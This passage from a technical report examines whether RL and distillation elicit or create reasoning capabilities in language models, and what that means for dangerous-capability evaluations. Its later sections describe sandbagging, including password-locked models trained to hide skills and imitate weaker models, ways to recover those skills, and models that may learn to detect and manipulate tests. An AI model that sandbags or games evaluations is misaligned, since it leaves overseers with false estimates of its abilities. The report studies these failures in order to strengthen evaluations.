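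On five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had left 538 problems unsolved in total, and 226 of these became solvable. After training, 350 problems were unsolved, so the trained models must also have lost 38 that the starting models could solve. The table gives pass@256 on MATH500, the largest of the three benchmarks.

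| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.4% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.6% | 55.4% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 84.2% | 85.6% |

Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low, which casts doubt on whether these gains at 256 attempts show creation. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved no AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and 23.3% in 256. Lin and Xu, testing Qwen3-8B without tools, measured 63.3% and 90.0%. After the curriculum, Cai and colleagues' model still reached only 50% in 256 attempts, far below the 90.0% that Lin and Xu measured before any additional training. A tight limit on answer length, a different prompt or a mismatch in answer format could explain the difference. If so,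 training could have raised the score by teaching the model to finish its answers in the expected form.

Results without a teacher support the same conclusion. On AIME 2025, ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training, but its benchmark scores imply about 53.

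The students are unlikely to have simply copied solutions, because the teacher demonstrated so few. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to solve 113 of the 1,948 training problems within 256 attempts. After the first round, in which the teacher wrote solutions to only 15 such problems, it failed on 41. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something that carries over between problems. That could be a method, a habit of checking, or a consistent answer format, and RL may have contributed as much as the teacher. Repeating the experiment without the teacher's solutions, but with everything else unchanged, would show how much the demonstrations contributed.

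### Copied style and small datasets

Imitation can also fail to pass on skill. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the models highly, but in targeted tests the models improved little on tasks that the training data did not cover well. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without much of its factual knowledge.

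Perplexity measurements by Wu and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model can likewise learn how its teacher writes without learning to solve the same problems. ProRL's starting model was one that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Wu and colleagues took Olympiad problems that neither model had solved and measured how well the starting model predicted stronger models' reasoning. Its perplexity was 1.62 on R1's reasoning and 5.98 on Claude Sonnet 4's, where lower means more predictable. R1's text may be easier to predict for reasons other than the distillation, but the student could evidently predict its teacher's prose well even on problems that it had failed thousands of times.

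Very small datasets raise a different doubt, which is that the demonstrations may only have elicited a skill, even if the skill is real. In *LIMO* (2025), Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 800 carefully chosen problems with worked solutions, and the model then solved more than half of the AIME 2024 problems. They argue that the model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining, and that the examples showed it how to use that knowledge in long reasoning.

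Dataset size can't confirm that account, because a few hundred examples could teach one powerful method that the base model never uses, while a million could repeat what it already does. A high pass@1 after training is equally compatible with either case.

### Sampling the base model on held-out problems

The test that Yue and colleagues applied to RL can separate these cases if it is applied just as strictly to distillation. Researchers would choose problems that do not appear in the teacher's data in any form, then sample the base model many times on each, with instructions that specify the answer format and a token limit high enough for it to finish. If the base model solves a problem at a rate above the chosen threshold, the demonstrations only made it more reliable. If the base model almost never solves the problem and the student often does, distillation created the capability at that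 sampling budget. If neither model solves the problem but people prefer the student's answers, the student has learned a style.

This would be feasible for the most promising result so far, the 49 Olympiad problems that SFT gained in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. The base model can probably solve some of the 49, because 256 samples can miss a rare success. Drawing 3,000 fresh samples for each would take 147,000 responses, fewer than the 172,800 used to test the base model on this benchmark originally. The student needs fresh samples too, because its earlier successes would determine which problems the researchers choose.

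To find out why distillation helped, researchers could use the same objective and training problems to fine-tune another copy of the base model on an equal number of its own accepted answers. The two fine-tuned models would then differ only in the source of their training solutions. If both solved the same held-out problems, the teacher's methods would have added little. If only the distilled model solved problems that the base model failed in 3,000 attempts, the new capability would most likely have come from the teacher's solutions.

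## Other ways to draw the line: prompts, small updates and internal features

Drawing thousands of samples shows which problems a base model can solve, but not why it usually fails on them. Researchers have proposed other tests of whether a capability was present before training. These tests examine whether a prompt can bring it out, how much the weights have to change, what the network represents internally, or how reliably the model succeeds when it tries. Each test implies its own definition of a capability and sometimes gives a different result from accessible support.

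### Two opening tokens

Under one definition, a base model already has a capability if a fixed prompt or a different decoding rule can match the effect of training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for using this test. It fixed the first two tokens of every response and let the base model write the rest. Starting Olmo-3-7B's responses with a full stop and two line breaks, followed by "Okay", raised its pass@1 on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, while a version trained with RL directly from the same base model scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised the score from 72% to 87%.

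The researchers found these openings without an answer key. They listed the 20 openings the base model was most likely to write, sampled 16 continuations of each on 30 training problems, and chose the opening whose continuations most often agreed on a final answer. Choosing one of 20 openings supplies at most about 4.3 bits of information, and the same opening is used for every problem, so it can't contain the solutions and the skill must already have been in the model.

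RL also made these openings more common. In the researchers' own training runs, it raised the probability of the opening from 0.14 to 0.65 for Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 for Qwen. Given the same preceding text, the base and RL-trained models differed most in their predictions for the first two tokens. When base Olmo continued an opening written by the RL-trained model, it was about as accurate as that model.

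This test usually agrees with accessible support if the base model sometimes writes the opening unprompted. If it does so with probability q and then succeeds with probability s, its ordinary success rate is at least q × s. Supplying the opening can therefore raise the success rate by a factor of at most 1/q, which is about 7 for Olmo and 25 for Qwen. With ordinary sampling, Qwen would need about 400 attempts to produce 16 that begin with "Alright,".

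The two criteria can disagree when a solution's opening is very improbable. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of that data and retrained the model. Answers starting with "Chicken" then reached 37.2% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for the same opening without the replacement. Answers starting with "Okay" still reached 38.3%, but the retrained model assigned that opening a probability of only about one in two million. A prompt can therefore easily reach solutions starting with "Okay" that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. The model can still solve many of the same problems after "Chicken", so the criteria disagree here more about which solutions it can reach than about which problems it can solve.

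The replacement experiment also shows that the effect of an opening depends on what the model has learned to associate with it. None of the openings the researchers tried worked for Llama-3.1-8B. A skill that a prompt elicits from Olmo's base model may have been created earlier, when developers trained the model on reasoning examples.

The definition must limit what the prompt may contain. If the prompt could include the full solution, every capability would count as latent, and a hint written for one problem can supply the key idea needed to solve it. A short opening that is the same for all problems avoids this difficulty.

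### Sampling from a sharper distribution

Changing the decoding rule can also make a base model more accurate. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draw responses from the power distribution

π(y) = p₀(y)^α / Σ p₀(y′)^α,

where p₀(y) is the base model's probability of a complete response and the sum runs over all responses. With α above 1, probable responses become more probable.

Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it sharpens each token's probabilities regardless of what can follow. Suppose a model has four possible answers. One begins with A and has a probability of 40%, and the other three begin with B and have 20% each. With α = 2, power sampling chooses the A answer 57% of the time. Sampling at the corresponding temperature squares the first token's probabilities, 40% for A and 60% for B, so it chooses the A answer only 31% of the time.

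There are too many possible responses to add up all their probabilities, so the algorithm approximates the power distribution. It repeatedly picks a random point in the text, rewrites everything after it, and compares the probabilities of the new and old versions to decide whether to keep the new one. Karan and Du report results close to GRPO's on MATH500 and better than GRPO's on HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the RL model's training domain.

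Power sampling is a form of reweighting. Setting the reward to ln p₀(y) and β to 1/(α − 1) in the earlier formula for the RL optimum gives exactly this distribution. The model's log-probability replaces the verifier's score, so the method adds no outside information about which answers are correct. It helps only if correct responses tend to be more probable than wrong ones.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) later found much smaller gains when they applied power sampling to three base models on MATH-500. It raised pass@1 by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points over ordinary sampling, or 18% to 27% of the gain from RL. On AIME it gave no consistent benefit. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, so the limit of 8,192 tokens may have lowered the method's scores.

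A better approximation might also help. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original algorithm chooses its rewriting points uniformly, even though the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few uncertain points. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster and matches or beats the original in 13 of 16 comparisons.

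With 256 attempts per problem, the Qwen3-4B base model solved 61.6% of 120 AIME problems and its RL-trained version solved 61.4%. Lucky guesses may account for some of these solutions but are unlikely to account for most. This suggests that RL's gain on AIME is not a new capability, although it would look like one if power sampling were the test. A prompt or decoding rule that works is therefore good evidence of elicitation, but one that fails is weak evidence of creation, because another might have worked.

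### Decisions after the opening

On the same 120 problems, RL raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Starting every response with "Alright", as the RL-trained model does, raised it to 13.2%, achieving 35% of RL's gain. Wang and colleagues had found that an opening could match RL on AIME 2024, but they used a larger model and allowed nearly 32,000 tokens per response. Their opening made Olmo's responses about 40% longer on average, so a tighter token limit could hide part of the benefit.

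To find the source of the remaining gain, Zhang and colleagues ran the base and RL-trained models side by side. The base model generated most of the text, but wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, they used the RL-trained model's token. This replaced about 4% of tokens, including the opening word, and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Using the base model's most probable token at those positions, after the same opening, raised pass@1 to only 14.7%, so most of the benefit came from the RL-trained model's token choices and not just from less randomness. Simple rules that inserted "Wait" lowered accuracy to 4.5%.

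The paper's subtitle calls these choices "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", which suggests another criterion, that training creates a capability if success depends on such decisions. But the base model can give a token a substantial probability without ranking it at the top. The combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so about 250 came from the RL-trained model. If the base model gave each of these a 30% chance, it would make all the same choices about once in 10^130 attempts.

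Most of those choices probably don't matter. Zhang and colleagues examined successful responses to problems the base model had failed 16 times and found that about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. The base model would make all the decisive choices in 2.7% of attempts if there were only three of them, but about once in 170,000 attempts if there were ten. The number of borrowed tokens therefore doesn't show whether the solution was in the base model's tail or behind a barrier.

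With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems. It beat the RL-trained model by a statistically significant margin, but its lead over the base model was not significant. The researchers say the result does not establish that RL creates reasoning paths the base model lacks.

### How much does training have to change?

If a capability is latent, a very small update might be enough to release it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tests this by training only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. The paper reports that training 10 to 100 parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands, out of the billions in a typical model, can recover 95%.

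*Bits That Count* measures the information that a model learns instead of the number of parameters that change. It uses excess description length (EDL), which Donoway, Joren and colleagues define in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) as

EDL = Σ (loss on a training example before learning from it − final test loss),

with the sum taken over all training examples. Suppose a model starts by guessing on questions with four options, so its loss is 2 bits per question. If one example reduces the loss to 0.1 bits, the EDL is about 1.9 bits. If the loss falls steadily to the same level over 10,000 examples, the EDL is about 9,500 bits. *Bits That Count* finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching, and that a single example is sometimes enough. Its controlled experiments link this difference to whether the model had relevant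 knowledge beforehand.

A small update can still carry decisive information. The secret key from the earlier example, with 20 random letters and digits, contains about 119 bits, and ten parameters stored at 16 bits each can hold 160. Training might fail to encode the key in ten randomly chosen parameters, but the low parameter count doesn't rule it out. The base model has almost no chance of guessing the key, so learning it counts as creation under accessible support, but as elicitation under a test based only on the size of the update.

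Donoway and colleagues explain why one example can have such a large effect. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain input. If the correct answer is "yes", that one label identifies the rule and so supplies ten bits. Donoway and colleagues suggest that elicitation often works this way, with an example showing a pretrained model which of its existing skills to use. But it can take the same number of bits to tell a model which skill to use as to tell it a short fact it lacks.

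A large update may add little capability, because a model can learn a lot about a teacher's wording and answer format without learning to solve harder problems. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer tokens. EDL also depends on the training algorithm, so the same data can produce different values at different learning rates.

Random changes to the weights make the evidence for latent capabilities easier to interpret. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) add random noise to all of a model's weights, test many such variants on a small training set, and use the best ones to vote on each answer. For models with up to 8 billion parameters, voting among the best 50 variants mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO with the same training compute.

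The noise contains no information about the task, so the training set only affects which variants are chosen. Choosing the best of 5,000 variants supplies about 12 bits of information, and choosing 50 of them supplies about 400. The rest of the variants' ability must come from pretraining. But some of the improvement may have little to do with new reasoning, because voting alone raises accuracy and Gan and Isola attribute part of the gain to better formatting.

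They also measure solution density, the probability that adding random noise to the weights raises the model's score by at least a chosen amount. In the Qwen2.5 family, this density increased with model size. They describe the weights around the pretrained model as a distribution whose support already contains specialists for particular tasks. Gaussian noise gives every possible set of weights some probability density, so this is literally true of any network. As with support over text, the useful quantity is how often a search succeeds.

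This criterion conflicts with accessible support when a slightly altered model regularly solves a problem that the original model fails in thousands of attempts. The two models' weights are close, but ordinary sampling from the original would not find the solution.

### Features inside the network

Under another definition, the base model has a capability if it already contains the internal features that the trained model uses. Researchers can look for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's activations (the numbers passing between its layers) into components, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these components correspond to something recognisable, such as an arithmetic operator or a paragraph break.

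In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one autoencoder on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 12 later RL checkpoints, which let them follow the same features throughout training. RL mostly strengthened features related to formatting and the layout of reasoning steps. Adding these features to the starting model raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2% when answers had to use the required format, slightly above the RL-trained model's 17.5%. When answers were counted as correct regardless of format, RL had raised accuracy only from 27.5% to 30.8%. The paper's claim that such features recover about 80% of RL's gain therefore mostly concerns formatting. A longer run improved the answers themselves, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

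The researchers also looked at 29 grade-school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples and succeeded on 23.5% of individual attempts, so the improvement is clearly elicitation by the accessible-support criterion.

The results for features involved in arithmetic reasoning were more mixed. Removing them from the RL-trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. The reasoning features gradually fade as the base model writes, but stay active in the RL-trained model. Forcing them to stay active in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that RL had added.

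If a model has a capability only when researchers can switch it on by adding features, this experiment suggests that RL created most of the gain. Repeated sampling gives better evidence that the base model could already solve such problems. The base model's occasional correct solutions require activity that changes from token to token, and adding a fixed vector to the activations may be too crude to reproduce that activity.

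Internal evidence can also overstate what a model can do. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to identify which capabilities a request called for. The probes were right 92% to 95% of the time, but the models, when prompted with four examples, were right only 54% to 69%. Classifiers that saw only the text of the request reached 83% to 86%, so most of what the probes detected was available without the model.

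*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) fine-tuned models until they no longer showed a skill in their output. Their activations still contained much of the relevant information, and the models relearned the skill from fewer examples than a control model needed. Internal features may therefore be a better guide to how easily a model can learn a skill than to what it can already do.

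### What a model would do if it tried

In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose a conditional account, in which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. This fits how people talk about ability. People wouldn't usually say that a beginner who hits the bullseye once in a thousand throws can hit it, or that a program that types at random can prove theorems, however many attempts it gets.

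The conditional account and accessible support differ on behaviours that the base model rarely produces. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts even with the best prompt, and training raises this to nine times in ten. On the conditional account, the base model lacked the capability and training created it. Under accessible support with 8,192 attempts, the same gain counts as elicitation.

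*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) shows how much requiring reliability can lower a model's score. It compares the share of questions a model answers correctly under at least one wording with the share it answers correctly under every wording. Suppose there are five wordings and the model has an independent 80% chance of answering each correctly. It will get at least one right more than 99.9% of the time, but all five only 33% of the time. The gap between the two measures tends to be widest for models of moderate ability.

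A language model may not have intentions, so someone has to define what counts as trying. In Olmo's results, responses that began with "Okay" contained phrases about checking the work 97% of the time, compared with 5% for those that began with "To". If starting the response with "Okay" counts as making the model try, the base model was already about as capable as its RL-trained version, but if an ordinary prompt is the standard, RL made it substantially more capable. Allowing fine-tuning would credit the model with still more capability, and *The Elicitation Game* found that fine-tuning was the most effective way to recover skills that models had been trained to hide.

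The conditional account is useful for deciding whether someone can depend on a model. It is less useful for explaining a training gain, because it does not distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from one in a trillion. Accessible support does, but it requires a specified budget. The conditional account instead requires a standard of reliability and a definition of trying.

The table applies the criteria to the report's opening example, the 20-step task and the secret key. For the conditional account, it uses an ordinary prompt and a reliability standard of 80%.

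| Criterion | Success rises from once in 1,000 attempts to nine in ten | Reliability of each of 20 steps rises from 50% to 90% | Model learns a random 20-character key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible support with 8,192 ordinary attempts | Elicitation | Creation | Creation |
| Fixed prompt or decoding rule | Elicitation if one gives similar reliability | Elicitation if one gives similar reliability | Creation, unless the prompt contains the key |
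| Small update | Elicitation if a small update is enough | Elicitation if a small update is enough | Elicitation if about 119 bits counts as small |
| Internal features | Elicitation if the base model has the features used | Elicitation if the base model has the features used | Creation |
| Reliable success when trying | Creation | Not yet a capability, since a full attempt succeeds only 12% of the time | Creation if the model recalls the key reliably |

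## What the distinction means for safety evaluations

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. They often treat a low score as evidence that the model will be safe in use. That conclusion depends on three assumptions:

1. The evaluators got the best performance out of the model that they could.
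2. After release, people can only elicit capabilities that the model already has.
3. Nobody will put more effort into elicitation than the evaluators did.

If all three hold, the measured level is an upper bound on what the model will do.

The first assumption fails if the evaluators use a poor prompt or if the model is sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). The second fails if someone creates a new capability after release, for instance by training the model on new data or a stronger model's solutions, or by connecting it to a tool that supplies missing information. The third fails if later users have larger budgets. If a model completes a dangerous task once in a thousand attempts, evaluators who make 100 attempts will probably see no success, while a group that makes 10,000 will almost certainly see one.

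More samples and better prompts can reveal a capability that evaluators have missed, but only if the model already has it. To anticipate a capability that the model will acquire only through later training, evaluators have to do similar training themselves or leave a safety margin for it.

### Models with a known hidden skill

Evaluators usually can't check whether they have elicited all of a model's capabilities, because they don't know what it can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding skills in models themselves. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the skill without the password and compared the result to the model's score with the password.

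The main experiments covered programming, mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and explaining mistakes in code. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less information than a complete solution.

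Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others, and it could also unlock skills that the researchers had hidden behind a different password.

Fine-tuning on weak demonstrations left much of the skill hidden. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

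If evaluators have no good demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer, they can use RL instead. In one method, expert iteration, the locked model attempted 640 problems per round, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers. Fifty rounds recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining mistakes. The results were worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at such problems. RL failed when the locked model produced random tokens instead of weak answers.

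The number of successes available for training explains much of this pattern. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts produces about 64 correct answers per round, enough to fill the training set. If a model succeeds in 0.01% of attempts and training doesn't change that rate, it produces one correct answer about every 16 rounds, or three in the whole experiment.

Password-locked models are a fairly mild test because both prompting and further training have elicited their skills easily, as *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the strong version specifically for each task, which may have made the skill easier to recover than a naturally hidden one. In a small experiment with models that never had an unlocked version, recovery took two to four times as much data, though the amount was still small.

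Later studies disagree about which elicitation method works best. In *The Elicitation Game*, prompting recovered hidden skills on multiple-choice questions, but on programming tasks only fine-tuning worked for the models the researchers had made more resistant. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for two password-locked versions of Mistral, an open model. Putting five worked examples in the prompt gave accuracies of 58% and 51%, while fine-tuning averaged between 18% and 39%. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that changing a model's internal activations worked as well as fine-tuning across eleven password-locked models. An evaluator who tries only one method could therefore miss much of what a model can do.

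### Which budget should evaluators use?

Suppose a password-locked model fails a programming task in 8,192 ordinary attempts, then solves it reliably after fine-tuning on one demonstration of a different task. The fine-tuning created the capability if the budget covers only sampling, but the capability was already accessible if the budget also includes brief fine-tuning.

The second description fits this case better. The researchers know the model had the skill, and one demonstration is far too little to teach a model to program. On two of the four main tasks, fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's answers slightly improved performance. Those answers were no better than what the locked model already produced, so the improvement probably came from the hidden skill.

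Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the skill. By that definition, a password-locked model has the skill all along, because the password is such a prompt. But an evaluator who doesn't know the password can't apply the definition, and the researchers acknowledge that it leaves out capabilities that only fine-tuning would bring out.

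Researchers who want to know what a training run added have to exclude further training from the base model's budget. Safety evaluators don't have that reason to exclude it, because they want to find out what people could get the model to do. They can set the budget to match the access and resources those people will have. If users can only send prompts, the budget should cover prompts, repeated samples and any software they could build around the model. If users can download the weights, it should also cover fine-tuning.

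The difference between elicitation and creation affects how much risk the model adds. If a few harmless examples bring out a dangerous skill, almost anyone with fine-tuning access can obtain it. If the model has to learn the skill from thousands of expert demonstrations, a user must first obtain them, and anyone who can may already have much of the dangerous knowledge. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by taking a second model known to lack the skill and fine-tuning it on the same data. If both models improve equally, the skill probably came from the data.

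### Improvements after release

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much people can improve a model after its initial training. It expresses each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to give the same benefit. If a model with better prompts matches one trained with five times as much compute, the gain is 5. The table gives some of the paper's estimates.

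| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Training a verifier to choose among 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
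| Training the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |

Epoch AI, which took part in the study, puts the typical gain at between 5 and 30 on relevant benchmarks. The one-time cost was always below 10% of the cost of pretraining and often below 0.1%, so many more people can afford these improvements than can afford to train a leading model.

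The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results from researchers who may have chosen benchmarks that favoured their methods. The gain can also vary enormously between benchmarks. For InstructGPT, it was over 3,900 on following instructions but zero on many standard language tests. A high figure may mean only that extra training compute does little for that benchmark. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into many models, so evaluators can't simply add the 2023 gains to a current model's score.

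A compute-equivalent gain also doesn't distinguish eliciting an existing capability from creating a new one. A prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning leaves the weights unchanged, while fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations may teach new methods. Either can make a released model more dangerous than it appeared in its evaluation.

Davidson and colleagues therefore recommended that evaluators use the best available enhancements, treat the results as a lower bound, and add a safety buffer so that developers introduce protective measures before the model reaches the level they consider dangerous. The paper's example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and met a threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

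A buffer based on complete tasks can give little warning when success depends on many steps. In the earlier 20-step task, an evaluator who scores only complete attempts would see almost no successes when each step is 50% reliable, but a pass under the 10% rule when each step is 90% reliable. Testing the steps separately would show the model's progress much earlier, when it was still 50% reliable on each one.

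### What developers' frameworks ask for

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company evaluates models during development and before deployment, and that it designs its elicitation to detect specific levels of dangerous capability. If a model is sandbagging, OpenAI plans either to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or to use a conservative upper bound on what the model could do without sandbagging.

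The framework also describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of such evaluations is to establish an upper bound. The objection is sound when a developer uses a low score to justify releasing a model without safeguards. A lower bound that is already at a dangerous level is enough to justify adding safeguards, because better elicitation can only raise the estimate.

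OpenAI can also act before it has proof that a model has reached a dangerous level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the framework, a model at the critical level needs safeguards during development as well as before deployment. When a developer treats being unable to rule out a capability as a reason for caution, weak elicitation no longer automatically favours release, as long as the evaluators are candid about what their tests could have missed.

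Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level. Under that rule, an evaluation that underestimates a model's capabilities delays the safeguards.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show whether a model has passed a risk threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, and requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports that cover capabilities, threats and safeguards together. Such an argument can account for later improvements in elicitation. But the policy acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment,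 and that models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. Outside reviewers therefore need to know how hard the evaluators tried to elicit the model's capabilities.

Evaluations also go out of date. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes elicited latent capabilities long after a model's release. When a better elicitation method appears, a developer can test its model again. If necessary, it can then restrict access to a model kept on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of weights it has published.

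### What ten failed attempts show

Suppose evaluators report only that a model failed a dangerous task in all ten attempts. A success rate as high as about 26% is plausible at 95% confidence, by the earlier formula for samples with no successes. A model that succeeds 10% of the time, enough to pass under Anthropic's 2023 rule, would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. The evaluators would need 29 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%.

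Testing more tasks gives a more precise estimate of the model's average success rate, but not of its success rate on each task. If the model fails all ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, its average success rate is probably below about 1.5%, but its rate on any one task could still be around 26%. This matters if one task is much more dangerous than the rest.

A low success rate is more dangerous when users can recognise a success. At a rate of 1%, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. A user can often find out quickly whether a program works, but checking a laboratory procedure may take weeks and specialist equipment, so a 1% success rate helps an attacker more with programs than with laboratory procedures.

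A report that lets readers judge the result would state:

- how the model generated its answers, including the model version, prompts, sampling settings and any search program, and whether the evaluators had switched off refusals and other safeguards;
- how many samples the evaluators drew for each task, how many succeeded, and the highest success rate that remains plausible;
- the token limit for each attempt, and how many attempts reached it;
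- which tools the model could use, and any limits on time or the number of calls;
- how much fine-tuning the evaluators did, where the demonstrations or rewards came from, and whether performance was still rising when they stopped;
- how the verifier judged success, how often it makes mistakes, and whether anyone read the accepted answers and a sample of the rejected ones.

Suppose evaluators report that a model failed all 3,000 attempts at a task, with up to 100,000 tokens per attempt, access to Python, and prior fine-tuning on 500 expert demonstrations. If the verifier was reliable and the model wasn't sandbagging, its success rate under those conditions is probably below 0.1%. A user with a better search program or a stronger model's solutions to train on might still do better.
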